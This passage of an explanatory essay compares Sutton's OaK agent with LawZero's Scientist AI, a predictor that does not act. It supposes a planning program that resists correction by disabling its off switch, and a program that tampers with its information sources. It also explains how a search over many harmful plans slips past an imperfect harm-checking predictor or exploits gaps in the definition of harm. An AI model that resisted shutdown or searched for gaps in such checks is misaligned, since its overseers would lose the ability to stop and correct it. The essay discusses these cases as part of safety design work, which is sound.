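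This loop works like the planner in Sutton's design, with the predictor as the transition model. But an OaK agent's values and subtasks develop under the influence of reward for as long as it runs, while LawZero's design puts the goal in a program that people can read, and the goal never shapes the predictor. This removes one way for unwanted goals to arise during training. If resisting correction would serve the stated goal, however, the program will still resist, and better predictions will help it resist successfully.

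LawZero addresses this by having the predictor also estimate how likely each action is to cause a specified harm. If "people can no longer stop the robot" is on the list of harms, the predictor should give disabling the switch a high probability of harm, and the software will block the action. This is an advantage of a predictor that is not given the delivery as a goal.

The check is more likely to fail as the program considers more plans. Suppose the program finds 1,000 harmful plans that would all help with its goal, and the predictor wrongly approves 1% of them. About ten get through, and the program needs only one. The designers must also have defined the right harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says that a definition that held up against such a search would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with what people want. The paper argues that an imperfect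 definition is enough for its own purposes, because the predictor is never trained with that definition as a goal. This addresses the concern about the predictor, but a program could still search for gaps in the definition.

### Learning without acting

A system that never acts has to learn from whatever data people give it. Suppose hospital records show that 80% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 60% of those who didn't take it. The drug may have helped, or doctors may have given it to healthier patients. If both explanations predict the records equally well, more records of the same kind won't help decide between them, but a trial that assigned the drug by coin toss would.

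Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to suggest experiments for people to carry out. It would suggest each experiment in proportion to how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. The knowledge-seeking agents also pursue this reduction in uncertainty. People could refuse a dangerous experiment, and another copy of the predictor could check for harm first. If a program carried out the experiments automatically, the whole system would become a knowledge-seeking agent. Bengio and colleagues recognize that it might try to tamper with its sources of information, and propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider.

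Leaving the experiments to people works best in fields like medicine, where each one is expensive and slow anyway, and badly for the kind of learning Sutton studies, in which a robot tests thousands of small predictions by moving around. The Critterbot's prediction of its stopping time adjusted automatically when the floor changed, but a predictor trained on fixed records would have to be retrained to store such a change. People could instead include the latest measurements in each question, so that the predictor could account for the new floor. But Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding new observations and the system's own earlier answers back into its questions is one way to turn it into an agent.
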